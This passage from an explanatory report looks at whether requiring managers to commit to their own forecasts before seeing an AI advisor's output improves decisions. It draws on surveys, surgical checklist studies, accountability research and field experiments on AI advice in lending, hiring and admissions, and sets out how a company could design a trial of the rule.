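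No survey seems to have measured how often staff evade a rule of this kind, so the closest evidence is about company AI policies in general. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* summarises the largest survey, which the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG published in 2025. It covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to the school's *Media and Events* page. Almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as uploading sensitive information to a public chatbot. Sixty-six per cent said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 57 per cent said they hid their use of AI and presented its work as their own. The last figure is the most worrying for pre-commitment, because the form can't detect a forecast that someone secretly took from AI.

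KPMG sells advice on AI, so the survey isn't fully independent, but it is a better source than most alternatives. IT Brew's *Employees know about company AI policies, but break them anyway* reports a similar figure from Neon Cyber, a browser security vendor. In its survey of 227 US knowledge workers who use AI at work, 48.3% admitted to knowingly breaking a policy and 49.3% said they would use a tool before the company had approved it. Yet 63% said their company had a clear policy that they understood, so explaining the rules better may not help much.

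Both surveys relied on people's own reports, and they could count someone who once pasted a customer's name into a chatbot as a policy breaker, just like someone who does it daily. People might follow the rule on forecasts more often, because it only delays the AI's answer by ten minutes. Neon Cyber's co-founder Mark St. John warns that companies that block AI tools create friction and drive staff to find alternatives. If he is right, a short form inside the approved tool should cause less evasion than a ban, but a long one might not.

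A company can check its own records for signs that staff are evading the rule. Suppose managers' first forecasts differed from the AI's by 25% on average in the first few months and then by only 6%, though neither had become more accurate. The managers may have started to consult the AI first. Or they may still be following the rule but have come to repeat the AI's patterns, as Vicente and Matute's participants did after working with a biased AI. To find out which, the company could ask for a few forecasts in a meeting where nobody has a phone or laptop. If the gap returns to 25%, the managers can still forecast independently and probably weren't doing so at their desks.

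In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI advisor, but never told them whether they or the AI had been right. People who considered themselves experts accepted less and less of the AI's advice, even though all of it was sound. The decline was smaller when the AI withheld advice on some decisions, which seems to have spared these people some of the effort of comparing its view with their own. However, people who rated their expertise low tended to accept less advice from an AI that sometimes withheld it.

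The experiment didn't test a rule for staff, but it suggests that repeatedly comparing two judgments is tiring even when the advice is good. This is another reason to exempt small decisions such as filter reorders.

### Surgical checklists before and after they became policy

The best-documented case of a thinking step that spread by mandate is the surgical safety checklist, which has the operating team stop at fixed points to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced a 19-item version at eight hospitals in cities including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara, Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third, although teams did not complete every item.

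Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to adopt a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The table combines figures from Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* and NEJM Journal Watch. The last death rate in the table is calculated from the 8.5% relative fall given in *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital*.

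| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, eight hospitals | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Complications, eight hospitals | 11% | 7% |
| Deaths, Ontario | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications, Ontario | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant, although the study was large enough to easily detect a proportional fall in deaths like the one in the eight hospitals. A fall of that size would have meant roughly 360 fewer deaths in three months, compared with the actual fall of about 66.

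One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes on the checklist without having the discussions it calls for. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health argued this in an editorial on the study, reprinted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Hospitals reported their own compliance. Urbach and colleagues knew when each hospital had adopted a checklist but not how its surgeons used it. Three months may also have been too short for teams to learn to use the checklist well.

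The early study may also have overestimated the checklist's effect. Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, without a control group, so other changes at the eight hospitals could have contributed to the early result. Patient Safety Solutions mentions a debate over whether the checklist saved lives or an accompanying change in culture did. Ontario's death rate was also much lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

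Later studies give some support to the idea that implementation matters. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, describes a study of all acute hospitals in Scotland, where the checklist was part of a national safety programme. Surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery. But the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme. Intensive support did not always reduce deaths. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study in which hospital staff received team training, monitoring and coaching along with the checklist. Deaths did not fall (0.9% before and 1.0% after), though infections after colorectal surgery dropped from 24.1% to 11.5%.

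A company should expect at least as large a gap between a pilot and a mandate, because people who volunteer for a pilot usually believe in it and someone is watching whether it works. Compliance is also harder to check than in an operating theatre, where a colleague can hear whether the surgeon confirmed the patient's name. Nobody can observe whether the manager really thought about her range before typing it.

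### Judging how people decided or how it turned out

One way to encourage real effort is to hold the manager accountable. Process accountability requires her to justify how she reached her forecast, while outcome accountability judges her on how accurate it was. Outcomes are harder to fake, but they depend partly on luck. A port strike, for example, can make a careful forecast less accurate than a careless one. But if her boss judges only the process, she can satisfy him with a well-written form even if she put little effort into the forecast.

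Many older experiments favoured process accountability over outcome accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested both over a longer period in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, a mixture or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the rest. Those accountable for outcomes did better than those accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time. Process accountability led people to share more useful knowledge, and the mixture gave some of both benefits.

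For the kitchenware company, this suggests scoring the manager's accuracy over many forecasts while the planning analyst reviews her reasons. Scoring a single forecast would mostly measure luck. The tournament's forecasters got many results within ten months, but the manager gets her first result on the grinder after a year, so the advantage of outcome accountability may take much longer to appear for her.

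The most cited evidence that the decision process matters in firms is *The Case for Behavioral Strategy* (2010), by Lovallo and Sibony. They asked managers about 1,048 major business decisions, such as acquisitions and new products. The quality of the decision process explained about six times as much of the variation in results as the quality and detail of the analysis. Process quality included whether people had discussed uncertainties and views that contradicted the senior leader's.

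The managers described the process from memory, after they knew how the decision had turned out. They may have remembered similar debates as good when the acquisition succeeded and poor when it failed. Firms that debate well may also be better run in other ways. The study therefore can't show that making a firm debate more would improve its results. It also predates the kind of AI advisor this rule covers.

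Incentives also affect how much people add to an AI's advice. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examined a company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit when they collected and used "soft" information, meaning facts that are hard to record in a database, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. A product manager whose bonus depends on launching the grinder has a similar conflict, and requiring her to make a forecast before she consults the AI won't remove it.

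### Field experiments in lending, hiring and admissions

None of the field experiments on AI advice in organisations directly tests a rule requiring staff to think before consulting the AI. They do show that, when money or careers are at stake, what professionals add to an AI's advice varies greatly.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study conducted with one of Germany's largest savings banks. The researchers trained an AI to predict whether personal loans would default, and it was right for 73% of the loans in a test. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, using the same seven facts about each loan as the AI. They rated the risk and recommended for or against investing, then saw the AI's risk rating and could revise both answers.

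Every banker gave a rating before seeing the AI's, as a pre-commitment rule requires, so the experiment can't show whether that order helped. After seeing the AI's rating, bankers moved closer to it but still disagreed with its investment recommendation in 30% of cases. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not significant. The bankers had no information that the AI lacked, so the result fits the view that a human step adds little unless the person knows something the AI doesn't.

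In the second half of the experiment, the researchers offered ten of the loans to the bank's customers as investments, with €100 for each. The 130 customers in the analysis decided once without advice and once with it. Those who heard that a banker had worked with the AI followed the advice about 15.5 percentage points more often than those who received the AI's advice alone. The two sources made the same investment recommendation on eight of the ten loans and were each right on seven, though they rated the risk differently on six. The 15.5-point estimate allows for these differences.

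Customers followed the advice about as often when the researchers presented it as coming from a banker alone, so they probably weren't reasoning that a banker and an AI make a stronger team. In a later online experiment, Yang and colleagues found signs that people felt more emotional trust in advice that involved a banker. In the field experiment, the extra trust made customers more money because the advice was mostly good, but Yang and colleagues warn that such trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable.

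A company runs a serious risk if its staff fill in the required form without first making their own judgment. If a manager copies the AI's forecast of 60,000 and signs the form, the board may trust the forecast more than if it came from the AI alone, although her signature has added no information.

A field experiment on loan applications had a better result. *The Power of Disagreement*, by Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), reports that people and an algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. People had either limited or rich information about the borrower, and only some were shown the algorithm's reasons. But disagreement had a nonlinear effect, and Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that too much of it made decisions worse. The gains came from people correcting the algorithm in a fairly small number of cases.

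People found those cases largely by noticing when the algorithm's reasons contradicted its prediction. In the grinder example, the AI might forecast 60,000 units but list a loss of shelf space among its main reasons. According to Lu, evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons were right more often when they disagreed with it, though they did not disagree much more often. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

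Rules for human thinking need this kind of selectivity, which most forcing steps have not produced. But it came from showing people the AI's reasons, not from having them judge first. Reasons don't always help. In Mishra and colleagues' car experiment, explanations made people follow the AI more even when it was wrong. A company could combine the two approaches by hiding the AI's answer at first, then asking the manager to look for contradictions in it.

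In other settings, people add less or even make decisions worse. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm made 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than the human process. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, so its advantage must have come from the harder ones, for which a company would be most inclined to require human judgment.

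People may also pay less attention when an AI is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so the decisions they make together may be worse than with a weaker AI. He tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs each. Yang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that recruiters screened CVs less well when they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

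College admissions officers appear much harder to influence. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts? (2026)* covers 19,545 applications to a selective US college. Officers saw an algorithm's score beside each application, and the researchers randomly chose which of two similarly accurate models had produced it. Officers' decisions hardly changed when they saw the more favourable of the two scores. The officers may have weighed the scores sensibly against the rest of the file, or they may have ignored them. If they ignored the scores, they would not need protection from overreliance, and a think-first rule would only take up their time.

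Lending is the easiest of these settings to learn from, because lenders make thousands of similar decisions and eventually find out which borrowers repaid. A company that launches six products a year may make a few good corrections without seeing a measurable difference in its results.

### Training staff instead of adding a step

Training would take less time per decision than a new step, since staff do it once. But an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group gives reason to doubt that training makes people more careful (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*). Consultants with access to GPT-4 produced much better work on tasks that suited it. The researchers also designed a business case that the model usually got wrong, in which consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews.

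| Consultants on the business case | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Without AI | about 84% |
| With GPT-4 | about 70% |
| With GPT-4 and brief training | about 60% |

The training explained how to use the model effectively. It may have made consultants more willing to trust the model, or led them to spend their time on prompts instead of the case. Current models would probably solve that problem, so the exact percentages are out of date. But teaching people to use a tool without teaching them where it fails is probably still risky.

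Training helped Skitka's students reject wrong prompts, but that training was about the mistakes people make with automated aids. In a similar session at the kitchenware company, staff would review forecasts that the company's own AI advisor got badly wrong and discuss how they could have known. The company would need records of past forecasts to prepare the session, which is one reason to see training as a complement to pre-commitment. If the company wants to choose between them, it could compare them in a trial.

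### A trial that a firm could run

The company should randomly assign the rule to whole teams rather than to individual managers, because a manager who records her forecasts will talk to the colleague at the next desk. Assigning it by product would be worse still, because a manager who follows the rule for a grinder but not for a kettle may start to think about the kettle differently too. The comparison would then understate the rule's effect.

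One group of teams follows the rule and another uses the AI as before. Both groups forecast three months of sales for existing products, so results arrive quickly. The software logs when each person enters a forecast and when they first see the AI's. It also runs the AI on every product, even when nobody asks for its forecast, so the company can compare its teams with the AI alone.

The average miss is a good main measure, but it ignores ranges. Counting how often sales fall inside a 90% range has the opposite problem, because a manager can pass by giving enormous ranges. Statisticians combine width and accuracy in the interval score, for which lower is better. For a 90% range it is

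score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which sales fall outside it

If the company sells 42,000 grinders, the manager's first range of 25,000 to 60,000 scores 35,000, its width. A range of 55,000 to 62,000, which she might copy from an overconfident AI, scores 7,000 + 20 × 13,000 = 267,000. Averaged over many forecasts, the score rewards people for giving their honest ranges.

The effect of the rule may also change as people get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with repeated use. They propose a design in which some people always have the algorithm, some never have it, and the rest either gain or lose it at staggered times. They developed it for algorithms that recommend a single decision and don't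 change during the trial, but a company could use the same design to test a rule.

The table shows how far teams' forecasts might miss in the tenth month. (The figures are fictional.)

| Teams | Average miss |
|---|---|
| Never had the rule | 30% |
| Started it this month | 26% |
| Have had it for all ten months | 29% |
| Had it for nine months, then stopped | 28% |

The immediate effect compares teams that have just started with teams that never had the rule, and here it reduces the miss by 4 points. The habituation effect compares long-standing users with new ones, and here it adds 3 points back. The two sum to the global effect, a reduction of only 1 point:

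global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect = −4 + 3 = −1

A one-month pilot would have measured the 4-point gain. The last row shows what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, the difference between people who have just lost the treatment and people who never had it. Teams that stopped following the rule still do 2 points better than teams that never started, so in this example they have learned something that lasts. They also do slightly better than teams still following the rule, which might mean that the form has become a distraction.

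The company should compare all the teams it assigned to the rule, including those that ignored it, with all the teams it didn't assign. If it looked only at managers who filled in the form properly, it would compare its most conscientious staff with everyone else. Hospitals face the same problem if surgical teams skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

Most companies will find it hard to get enough forecasts. If misses vary with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement at the usual significance level, each group needs about

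2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ 5² ≈ 392 forecasts

That calculation assumes the forecasts are unrelated, but forecasts from the same team tend to go wrong together. If each team makes 20 forecasts whose misses have a correlation of 0.1, the company has to multiply the number of forecasts by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. It then needs about 1,140 forecasts from 57 teams in each group, and the staggered design would need more.

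A firm with a dozen teams could join with others in its industry or test only for a large effect. It could also compare each team's forecast error with the AI's on the same product, which removes some of the variation caused by products that are hard for everyone to forecast. If it still has too few forecasts, it will learn very little about whether the rule works from a result of "no significant difference".

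The trial should also record how many minutes each step takes and how often it delays an order. The company can include these figures in the break-even calculation. It can also decide before the trial starts how large a gain would justify keeping the rule, because the people who wrote the rule may otherwise accept any gain as enough.
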